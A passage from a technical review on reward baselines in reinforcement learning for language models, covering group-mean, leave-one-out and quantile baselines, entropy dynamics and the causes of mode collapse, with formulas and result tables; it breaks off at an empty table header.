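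A group baseline needs no training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also points out that it automatically adjusts for a prompt's difficulty, since every answer in the group responds to the same prompt. However, it is noisy. If p is 25%, the standard deviation is 0.16 for the mean of seven other answers and 0.43 for a single other answer.

Larger groups reduce this noise but leave room for fewer prompts. For a batch of B answers with m answers per prompt, Choi and colleagues show that the variance of the update, with a baseline of fixed quality, is

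(within-prompt variance + m × between-prompt variance) / B

Going from one answer per prompt to eight multiplies the second part by eight.

The critic proposed by Choi and colleagues avoids both drawbacks, because it is a linear regression on the model's internal activations and needs only two answers per prompt. Qwen3-4B trained with this critic averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for leave-one-out with two answers and 56.8% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with eight. In a separate mathematics experiment, training with the critic gave a score of 50.1%, compared with 49.3% for PPO with a full-size critic. When the researchers computed each answer's baseline from that same answer's activations, the score fell to 40.7%.

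The table lists the options. A quantile baseline replaces the group mean with another point in the group's reward distribution.

| Baseline | Extra cost | Effect on the average update | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic | a second large network | none from the baseline itself | advantages do not average about zero |
| Leave-one-out | G answers per prompt | none | many groups with identical rewards |
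| Group mean | G answers per prompt | shrinks it by (G − 1)/G | many groups with identical rewards |
| Group mean, divided by standard deviation | G answers per prompt | reweights prompts | tiny reward differences cause large updates |
| Quantile | G answers per prompt | reweights prompts | nearly all advantages have the same sign |
| Critic on internal activations | two answers per prompt and a regression | none if it uses only the other answer | predictions drift away from measured solve rates |

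### One group of eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and two are correct. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The table gives the advantages under each baseline, including a critic that overestimates the solve rate at 0.4.

| Baseline | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Critic predicting 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
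| Leave-one-out | +0.857 | −0.286 | 0 |
| Group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Group mean, divided by standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Quantile with K = 0.4, divided by standard deviation | +2.31 | 0 | +4.6 |
| Quantile with K = 0.8, divided by standard deviation | 0 | −2.31 | −13.9 |

The leave-one-out and group-mean rows differ by a factor of exactly 7/8. An answer's own reward makes up 1/G of the group mean, so

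r_i − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (r_i − mean of the others)

For every answer in a group of G, the reward minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the reward minus the mean of the other answers' rewards. Subtracting the mean of the others, called leave-one-out, gives an unbiased gradient estimate, so the expected update with the group mean is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. *Le Critique* therefore calls the group mean technically biased, while *Beyond Binary* (2026) calls it an unbiased leave-one-out estimator. They disagree only about this constant factor, which is equivalent to a slightly smaller step size. Adam, the optimizer used in most language-model training, rescales gradients and removes almost all of the difference.

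*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) found the same factor when the reward is agreement with the majority of the group. In this case, each answer affects the rewards of the others, so the usual independence argument fails. With three sampled answers and two possible responses, subtracting the group mean still gives exactly 2/3 of the average update without a baseline. Also dividing by the standard deviation gives √2 times the update without a baseline. With larger groups, the methods no longer differ by a constant factor.

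If all eight answers to a prompt are correct or all eight are wrong, each answer's baseline equals its reward and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. DAPO discards such groups and fills the batch with others, but the model still learns nothing from the discarded prompts.

### How dividing by the standard deviation reweights prompts

The standard deviation depends on the prompt's solve rate, so dividing by it changes how much each prompt counts. For groups of eight, we can calculate the effect exactly by averaging over the possible numbers of correct answers. The last three columns give the average update as a multiple of the true gradient of the solve rate.

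| Solve rate | Chance that all eight rewards are equal | Group mean only | Divided by standard deviation, G = 8 | Divided by standard deviation, very large G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.875 | 2.03 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.1 |

The figures for 75%, 95% and 99% are the same by symmetry. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts, which *Beyond Binary* calls a difficulty bias. The large-group formula, 1/√(p(1 − p)), overstates this bias for practical group sizes. It gives a prompt with a 1% success rate five times the weight of one at 50%, but with eight answers per prompt the ratio is 1.4.

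A rare success still causes a large single update. If only one answer in a group of G is correct, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for eight answers and 7.9 for 64. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the reward gap, so if half the answers score 0.501 and half score 0.499, their advantages are still +1 and −1. If that small difference is noise in a reward model, the policy learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality.

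### Entropy and the covariance between probability and advantage

A small change in the logits changes each probability by π(a) times the difference between that action's logit change and the average logit change. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(a), change in the logit of a)

where the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the logits of already likely actions rise most. With exact gradients and step size α, the identity becomes

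REINFORCE: −α × Cov(log π(a), π(a) × A(a))

natural gradient: −α × Cov(log π(a), A(a))

Suppose "wedding" has 90% probability and a reward of 1, and "party" now earns 0. V is 0.9, and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. Under REINFORCE, entropy initially falls by 0.036 × α per step. If "party" had the 90% probability instead, the covariance would be negative. Entropy would initially rise at the same rate and keep rising until the policy reached an even split.

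Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used this identity to explain why entropy drops sharply early in training. The covariance stayed mostly positive in their runs, which means that the models usually favoured answers that were in fact better. They also fitted a curve linking accuracy R to entropy H,

R = −a × exp(H) + b

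with fitted constants a and b. The curve implies that a model gains accuracy by giving up entropy and reaches a ceiling when entropy runs out.

Their own remedies show that this ceiling is not fixed. Clip-Cov blocks updates from some high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on such tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B, verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page of an open-source training library, gives averages over seven benchmarks of 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO's plateau. The fitted curve therefore describes runs without entropy control and does not limit what a model can learn.

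Cui and colleagues reported an exact match between the covariance and the measured change in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found only weak correlations when they repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They suspect the optimizer caused the difference, because they trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, while the REINFORCE and natural-gradient forms of the identity assume plain gradient steps.

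Two papers from 2026 analyse single samples instead of the average. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, show that sampling action a with advantage A changes entropy by about

−α × A × [π(a) × (ln π(a) + H) − B]

where B is the sum of π(x)² × (ln π(x) + H) over all actions x. The bracket is positive for likely actions and usually negative for unlikely ones. Reinforcing a likely token therefore lowers entropy, and reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. Penalising a token has the opposite effects, so penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy.

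Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, extend the analysis to networks, where logits share parameters. If an answer's probability is above a threshold set by the alternatives, a positive advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. They use this to explain why GRPO loses entropy even though its advantages sum to zero. In their runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, correct answers were consistently more probable than wrong ones, so reinforcing the correct answers lowered entropy by more than penalising the wrong ones raised it. Their method, Entrocraft, keeps only answers with negative advantages when entropy is below a target range and only those with positive advantages when it is above. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, it raised the chance of at least one success in 32 tries by 50% relative to the baseline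 method.

### The quantile baseline

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, proposed controlling entropy through the baseline itself. They replace the group mean with the K-quantile of the group's rewards, the smallest reward that at least a fraction K of the answers do not exceed. With rewards of 1 and 0, the quantile is always one or the other:

b = 0 if the group's solve rate is at most 1 − K

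b = 1 if the group's solve rate is above 1 − K

Their default, K = 0.4, puts the threshold at 60%. On harder prompts, only correct answers cause an update, which makes them more likely. On easier prompts, only wrong answers cause one, which makes them less likely. About 80% of all answers had an advantage of zero.

The table shows AIME 2024 results, in percent, when only the baseline changes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds.

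| Model and method | Pass@1, group mean | Pass@1, quantile | Pass@16, group mean | Pass@16, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 39.7 | 48.2 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Clip-Cov | 42.4 | 46.0 | 68.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, KL-Cov | 44.9 | 44.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO | 43.8 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 71.7 |

GSPO is another group-based method. The largest gain was 8.5 points, with DAPO. On AIME 2025, the same change raised pass@1 from 32.7% to 34.9%, and on AMC 2023, an easier competition, from 92.1% to 93.0%. With the 30B model, both AMC scores fell slightly.

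Wu and colleagues also varied K on Qwen3-8B. At K = 0.2, entropy stayed low and accuracy improved little. At K = 0.8, entropy and answer length grew, training became unstable and accuracy levelled off early. They recommend K = 0.6 for a run whose entropy is too low and K = 0.4 for one whose entropy is too high.

### Does a higher baseline raise entropy?

Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that a higher baseline always leads to higher entropy after the next update. They put r − b in place of the advantage in the REINFORCE identity:

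change in entropy ≈ −α × Cov(log π(a), π(a) × (r(a) − b))

This expression does increase with b, but it is not the average REINFORCE update. Sampling an action changes all the logits, not only its own. With J as the average reward, the average change in the logit of a is

α × [π(a) × (r(a) − b) − π(a) × (J − b)] = α × π(a) × (r(a) − J)

and b cancels. The proof leaves out the second term. Its formula would be correct for the simpler update in Turner and Einhorn's wedding example, which changes only the sampled action's logit.

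Chen and colleagues' formula for single samples shows how the cancellation works. In the table, the policy assigns 90% probability to "wedding", and the rewards are 1 and 0. Entropy changes are per unit of step size, for small steps.

| Baseline | After sampling "wedding" | After sampling "party" | Actual average | Wu and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.040 | 0 | −0.036 | −0.178 |
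| V = 0.9 | −0.004 | −0.320 | −0.036 | −0.036 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.356 | −0.036 | −0.020 |

The formula is correct only when the baseline b equals V. With b = 1, the policy changes only when it samples the wrong word. This update still lowers entropy because the wrong word is already unlikely.

The proof still fails when the baseline is computed from a finite group. Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and an answer's advantage depends only on its own reward and the number of correct answers in the group. Since the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over all answers, its averages over correct and wrong answers point in opposite directions. Raising correct answers and lowering wrong ones therefore move the policy the same way on average, and the expected update on one prompt is always a multiple of the gradient of its solve rate. For groups of eight at a solve rate of p = 25%, the multiple is 0.94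 with a quantile of K = 0.4 and no division, and 0.875 with the group mean. The quantile can change how much each prompt counts, but not the average direction of its update.

But the measured effect of K is real, so something outside this calculation must cause it. One possible cause is the sampling noise behind committal behaviour. The average includes rare answers that would cause large corrections, but a language model can write so many different answers that a training run never samples most of them.

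A second candidate is Adam. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) derives the same cancellation of b and then considers tokens that the policy never samples. Each group pushes the logit of such a token by minus the token's probability times the sum of the group's advantages. With plain gradient steps this push is negligible because the probability is tiny. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny but consistent push can move a parameter as far as a large one. When the advantages sum to a negative number, all the unsampled tokens gain probability and entropy rises, while a positive sum has the opposite effect.

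This fits the group of eight, where the sum is +4.6 at K = 0.4 and −13.9 at K = 0.8. It also means that an inaccurate critic can change entropy. The critic that predicted 0.4 when the group's solve rate was 0.25 gave a sum of −1.2. Decugis and colleagues warn that overestimating p inflates entropy and underestimating p causes entropy collapse. Repeating Wu and colleagues' comparison using plain gradient steps would test this explanation directly.

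Clipping is a third candidate, because it affects positive and negative advantages differently once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the answers. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping changed the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues' ablations also point to clipping. With a loose upper clipping limit of 0.28, ignoring wrong answers on hard prompts gave nearly the full benefit of the quantile baseline. With a limit of 0.20, ignoring correct answers on easy prompts mattered more.

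The loss function can also stop the baseline's contribution from averaging to zero. As Chen and colleagues write it, GRPO's objective divides each answer's update by its length. The average contribution of a baseline b is then b times the gradient of the average of 1/length, which is generally not zero. A positive baseline pushes down a wrong 100-token answer twice as hard as a wrong 200-token one, so the policy drifts towards longer answers.

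### Comparisons that measure accuracy and variety

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed one thing at a time. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The learner made four updates on each batch of answers in all rows except the first two.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy per try | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
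| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Only advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| GRPO, upper clipping limit raised from 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Positive advantages weighted to hold entropy near 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Learning only from correct answers gave the lowest entropy and a pass@64 slightly below that of the untrained model. Learning only from wrong answers kept entropy high, but accuracy per try was almost as low. Reusing each batch four times instead of once lowered pass@64 by three points and raised accuracy by less than one point. The best accuracy came at moderate entropy, which again contradicts the idea that a model must lose entropy to improve.

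Decugis and colleagues separated the weight of a prompt from the balance between its correct and wrong answers, which most methods change together. They trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming tasks and wrote the advantage as c(p) × (r − b), where c(p) is the weight of a prompt with solve rate p, r is the reward and b is the baseline. To vary the balance, they used the group mean as the baseline and divided negative advantages by a constant δ. Values of δ above 1 weakened the push against wrong answers and made entropy collapse. Values below 1 strengthened it and raised entropy, but too strong a push made the model lose useful skills from earlier training. They advise starting with advantages that sum to zero (δ = 1) and adding weight to wrong answers only if entropy collapses. They used δ between 0.3 and 0.5 for their 7B model and 0.8 for their 32B model.

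Pass@k depended mainly on the prompt weight. With the group mean as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the model learns fastest on prompts it solves about half the time, so on a dataset of mostly hard problems it improves more slowly on the hardest ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the share of unsolved problems fell with the number of tries k roughly as k^−0.39 before training and k^−0.34 after it. Ten times as many tries cut that share by a factor of 2.5 before training and 2.2 after. Multiplying each advantage by 1 − p, which favours harder prompts, kept the exponent at −0.39. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the best pass@100 came from weights that concentrated learning on prompts with solve rates between 25% and 40%.

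Across these methods, higher entropy did not mean higher diversity, whereas Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two. The results are compatible because the studies measured diversity differently. Jin and colleagues counted distinct word sequences, while Decugis and colleagues used pass@100, and a model can vary its wording without solving more problems. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7B model it trained solved 71.0% of the MATH500 problems. DAPO had the best accuracy there, at 77.2%, but a lower pass@64 than two other methods.

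*Not All Entropy Is Equal* also describes a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov whose MATH500 score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of them failed. Most groups then had identical rewards, so subtracting the group baseline left almost no learning signal to help the model recover. A separately trained critic would at least have produced non-zero advantages, although penalising failures alone might not have been enough to restore correct answers.

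### Baselines for older samples

Large training systems often learn from answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote. The baseline then no longer cancels. If the older policy μ chose the actions and J_μ is its average reward, the average change in the logit of a is

α × [μ(a) × (r(a) − b) − π(a) × (J_μ − b)]

Suppose the older policy μ chose "wedding" half the time, the current policy chooses it 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for "wedding" and 0 otherwise. With b = 0.5, the older policy's average reward, the "wedding" logit rises by 0.25 × α. With b = 0 it rises by only 0.05 × α. With b = −0.5 it falls by 0.15 × α, and repeated updates on the same samples bring the probability of "wedding" to 75%. A low baseline therefore keeps the policy mixed in this example, although it makes committal behaviour worse with fresh samples.

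*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains this as a pull towards the policy μ that generated the samples. When every reward r exceeds the baseline b, the policy moves towards probabilities proportional to μ(a) × (r(a) − b). When some rewards fall below the baseline, repeated updates can keep lowering the probability of the same failed answers without limit. Stability is guaranteed only if the baseline is no higher than the lowest reward, but then the updates no longer directly lower the probability of any answer.

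As a compromise, Arnal and colleagues' asymmetric REINFORCE sets the baseline slightly below the group mean. This gives more weight to successes and less to failures that the current policy might not repeat. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, with a KL penalty, this shift is equivalent to choosing a pessimistic value function or reward model. Moving the baseline above the mean is riskier on easy prompts, because a shift of 0.1 gives correct answers negative advantages once the solve rate exceeds 90%.

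A KL penalty further restricts the choice of baseline. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the reward minus β × ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) is the same for every action. For "wedding" and "party" with their original rewards of 1 and 0.5, an even reference policy and β = 0.5, this value is 0.81. Training on older samples leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the baseline equals this value at the optimum. The group mean of the penalised rewards does, but a constant with any other value would push the policy away from the optimum.

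Importance weighting makes the baseline free again. It multiplies each update by w = π(a)/μ(a), which corrects the average for the older policy's choices. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives the baseline with the least variance for this case. By the same calculation as for fresh samples, it is

b* = E[w² × r × ‖g‖²] / E[w² × ‖g‖²]

where g is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. It reduces to the group mean when the weights and gradient lengths are about equal. With older samples the weights can differ widely, so a few answers may dominate both the update and its best baseline. If one answer has a weight of 3 and seven have a weight of 1, the first counts for 9/16 of b* when the gradient lengths are equal, compared with 1/8 of the group mean.

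## Finding out whether the baseline caused mode collapse

When a language model starts giving nearly the same answer every time, the baseline is only one possible cause. The data from earlier training stages, the reward, the KL penalty, clipping and rounding errors can all reduce variety. Several of these often change at once between training runs, so a drop in variety after a change of algorithm doesn't identify the cause.

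### Measuring the loss of variety

When a language model has mode collapse, its answers to the same prompt are nearly alike. The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the example of models that won't write poetry without rhymes.

The easiest measure to collect is the entropy of each next-word choice, which training code can log as it runs. But entropy can stay high when a model varies its wording while always making the same point. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. On a story-writing task, a score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between two stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

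Counting distinct answers avoids this problem if someone can decide which answers count as the same. For free text, Karouzos and colleagues used the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different meanings in a set of answers. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1 if all mean the same to 16 if none are related. The average score over 15 tasks fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after training.

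For problems with checkable answers, the usual measure is pass@k. From n samples, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another solves half the problems every time and the rest never. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@16 is 99.998% for the first model and 50% for the second.

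Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also makes fewer kinds of mistake. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for the programming test MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval, another programming test.

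Comparing answers to different prompts is also useful. *RAGEN v2*, a study of agents trained over several turns, describes "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning looks varied for each prompt but hardly depends on the prompt. It attributes this to prompts whose sampled answers earn similar rewards, which weakens the task gradient but leaves regularisation at full strength.

### How RLHF came to be blamed

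*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher known as janus at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared two OpenAI models, the older davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the request changed the favourite, but text-davinci-002 still often gave the new favourite a probability between 10% and 70%.

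When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same noncommittal answer each time. Even after janus rewrote an earlier sentence, the answer often ended the same way. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

In the original title, janus blamed RLHF for the collapse, but later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model answers that human labellers rated highest. This is imitation learning, which has no baseline, so a baseline did not directly cause the best-known early example of collapse. However, the highly rated answers may have come from models trained with RLHF.

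*Mysteries of mode collapse* also discusses a summariser that OpenAI definitely optimised against human feedback. OpenAI had trained it too hard against a reward model, and it wrote its summaries in one odd template with recurring misspellings.

A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not appear, and across several prompts no model consistently had the lowest entropy. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF may keep a model's entropy close to the base model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

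Readers objected that the entropy of a single word can't show a collapse that develops over a whole text. One had found poems from text-davinci-003 far more uniform than those from text-davinci-002. The same reader recalled a model trained to write text with positive sentiment, whose stories all ended at a wedding party, whatever happened earlier. The Olmo 3 results support this objection, since meaning became less varied even as wording became more varied.

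Turner believed that RLHF was responsible for mode collapse in language models when drafting *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. According to a footnote in the published version, evidence since then had made RLHF seem less responsible, but Turner still considered the theoretical analysis correct under its assumptions.

### Variety after each stage of training

Developers usually train a base model further with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. SFT makes the model imitate example answers, and DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. Neither subtracts a baseline from a reward, so a baseline can't have caused any loss of variety in those two stages.

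Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints. The table gives the change in semantic variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Training path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

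The Think models imitated 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, and nearly all of their loss of variety came at that stage. The Instruct path started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with data from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data largely determines when variety disappears. This could explain why different earlier studies blamed SFT, DPO and the reward stage. The comparison is imperfect because a collapsed model may respond to training differently from a fresh one.

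On the Instruct path, reinforcement learning accounts for 5 of the 66 percentage points lost. Even if the baseline had caused that entire net loss, it would explain only about 8% of the total. These figures are averages, and the results differ widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety.

RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its 93% suggests that reinforcement learning did not cause most of the loss of variety, but part of the variety may have survived only because training had changed these models so little. They solved only 50–61% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

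The variety is also hard to restore. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell on hard tasks, but the final answers did not become more varied.

### Ratings that favour the typical answer

Preference data can favour typical answers before any learning algorithm uses it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Verbalized Sampling* that human annotators tend to prefer familiar text.

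The KL formula shows what such a preference does. Suppose a reward model adds c × ln π_ref(a) to the true quality of each answer a, so that answers more likely under the reference policy score higher. The optimum under a KL penalty of strength β is then

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(1 + c/β) × exp(quality/β)

If "wedding" and "party" are equally good and the reference policy prefers "wedding" by 1.5 to 1, unbiased ratings leave that ratio unchanged. With c = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the exponent to 11 and the ratio to about 86 to 1.

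Combining the views of different raters can also narrow a policy. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Chakraborty and colleagues found that RLHF with a single reward model can amplify a majority preference until it dominates almost completely. In both cases the collapsed policy earns the highest reward, so a better baseline would only help the learner find it sooner.

### A KL target that is already concentrated

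*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that, with common settings, even perfect optimisation with accurate rewards would produce a model with little variety. A small KL weight β magnifies slight differences in reward, and when rewards are equal, rare answers stay rare.

GX-Chen and colleagues also calculate when a better but rarer answer overtakes a common one. The two have equal probability at the optimum if

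β = (difference in reward) / (difference in reference log-probability)

In one toy problem, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05. The better answer had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a threshold for β of 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.1.

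Their remedy is the bonus for rare good answers mentioned earlier, which they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The learner sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as its anchor, z, the good answer in the batch with the highest reference probability. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

Putting this into the KL formula cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers have the same probability at the optimum. Other answers keep their original rewards.

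In the simplest language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward for writing either "1" or "2" in the correct format. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one run, across several seeds and values of β. That answer was usually "1", which the base model already favoured. In many of the runs with MARA, the model wrote both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

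The concentrated target can't fully explain this result unless the base model's preference was already extreme. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the KL optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between them. In runs where the model stopped writing "2" altogether, its policy had probably become narrower than the optimum. Plain gradients could account for the difference, because they increase the lead of the likelier of two equally good actions.

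MARA's gains were smaller on harder tasks. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer when trained with MARA and a forward KL penalty, and 3.88 with leave-one-out (standard error about 0.25 for each). The forward KL penalty measures the divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. Semantic diversity was practically the same, at 0.193 and 0.192. In a molecule-design task, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, about 4%, without increasing broader structural diversity.

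### Binary rewards and exact gradients

A reward of 1 or 0 does even less to keep a policy varied. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that any policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum expected reward, whether it repeats one answer or uses them all. Adding a KL penalty favors some of these policies over others. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions of the correct ones unchanged.

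A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Memorising one correct answer is easy, but keeping hundreds of them in the right proportions requires getting every word choice right. Dymetman argues that a small β then pushes the policy towards a few memorised answers, because even a slight gain in correctness outweighs any loss of variety.

A toy model that generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, illustrates this. An answer is correct if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model generates one of them about 35% of the time. The trained policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy cannot represent the filtered model. Dymetman calculated all gradients exactly and trained from the base model at different values of β.

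| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. Exact gradients have no sampling noise, so no unbiased baseline could have prevented this collapse.

The restriction on the policy does not explain why it collapsed from a few sequences to one. A policy with the same restriction could always write 0 first and last and leave the middle token free. Its answers would all be correct, and it would stay closer to the base model than a policy that writes only 000, so it would score higher on the penalised objective at every β. Training therefore did not reach the best available policy. Dymetman found a similar collapse at small β even when the policy could represent the filtered model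 exactly, but the collapse was much smaller when training started from a solution for a larger β.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy on larger models. They replaced the usual KL penalty with divergences that penalise a policy for dropping answers the initial model gave, and reported better pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. Sinha and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the expected-return objective and change that instead.

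### A collapse that came from rounding

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that common training software rounds the model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, before calculating the probability ratios used in clipping. In the paper's measurements, this rounding made tokens reach the upper clipping limit more often and the lower limit less often.

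The upper limit restricts how much the learner can raise the probability of rare successful tokens, and the lower limit restricts how much it can reduce the probability of unsuccessful ones. Entropy tends to fall when updates hit the upper limit more often or the lower limit less often. DAPO sets its upper limit further from 1 than its lower limit, which should help preserve entropy.

When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps, entropy collapsed. When they then calculated the ratios from unrounded outputs and switched training to float16, which represents numbers of ordinary size more precisely, entropy rose instead. They made both changes at once, so this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

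They also proved that rounding biases the ratio upward on average, but that bias looks too small to explain the result. Between −8 and −4, bfloat16 log-probabilities are spaced 1/32 apart, so rounding can change a ratio by up to about 3%. These errors go in both directions. If they are independent, the average bias is less than 0.01%, compared with a clipping limit of 20% or more. The measured clipping rates and the outcome of the experiment are much stronger evidence.

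### How much collapse researchers have traced to baselines

So far, researchers have traced very little of the observed collapse to baselines. The clearest evidence that a baseline can matter comes from Wu and colleagues' quantile experiments, in which changing the quantile raised or lowered entropy. Those experiments show that an unusual baseline can counteract a collapse, but they don't show that the group mean caused it.

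Other comparisons showed almost no effect. In the creative-question experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO ended with 3.96 distinct kinds of answer and leave-one-out with 3.88, a difference well within the error. Petrenko and colleagues compared GRPO with LOOP, which uses the leave-one-out baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation, and found that they behaved very similarly.

In the same experiments, RLOO and LOOP differed greatly even though both use the leave-one-out baseline. RLOO makes one update on each batch of fresh answers, while LOOP goes through each batch twice in smaller pieces and clips the updates. LOOP closely resembled GRPO, which lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO lost considerably less. In this case, reusing samples mattered more than the choice between two group baselines.

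However, these comparisons could hardly have revealed a harmful baseline, because advantages calculated with the group mean and with the leave-one-out mean differ only by a constant factor, and both baselines stay close to the policy's average reward. The theory gives more reason to suspect a baseline that stays well below the average, such as zero when rewards are positive or the estimate of a critic that learns too slowly, but none of these experiments tested one.

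### A procedure for finding the cause

The tests below start with the cheapest. The second column describes a baseline that is unbiased but noisy or too low.

| Test | Result if the baseline is responsible | Result if something else is | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
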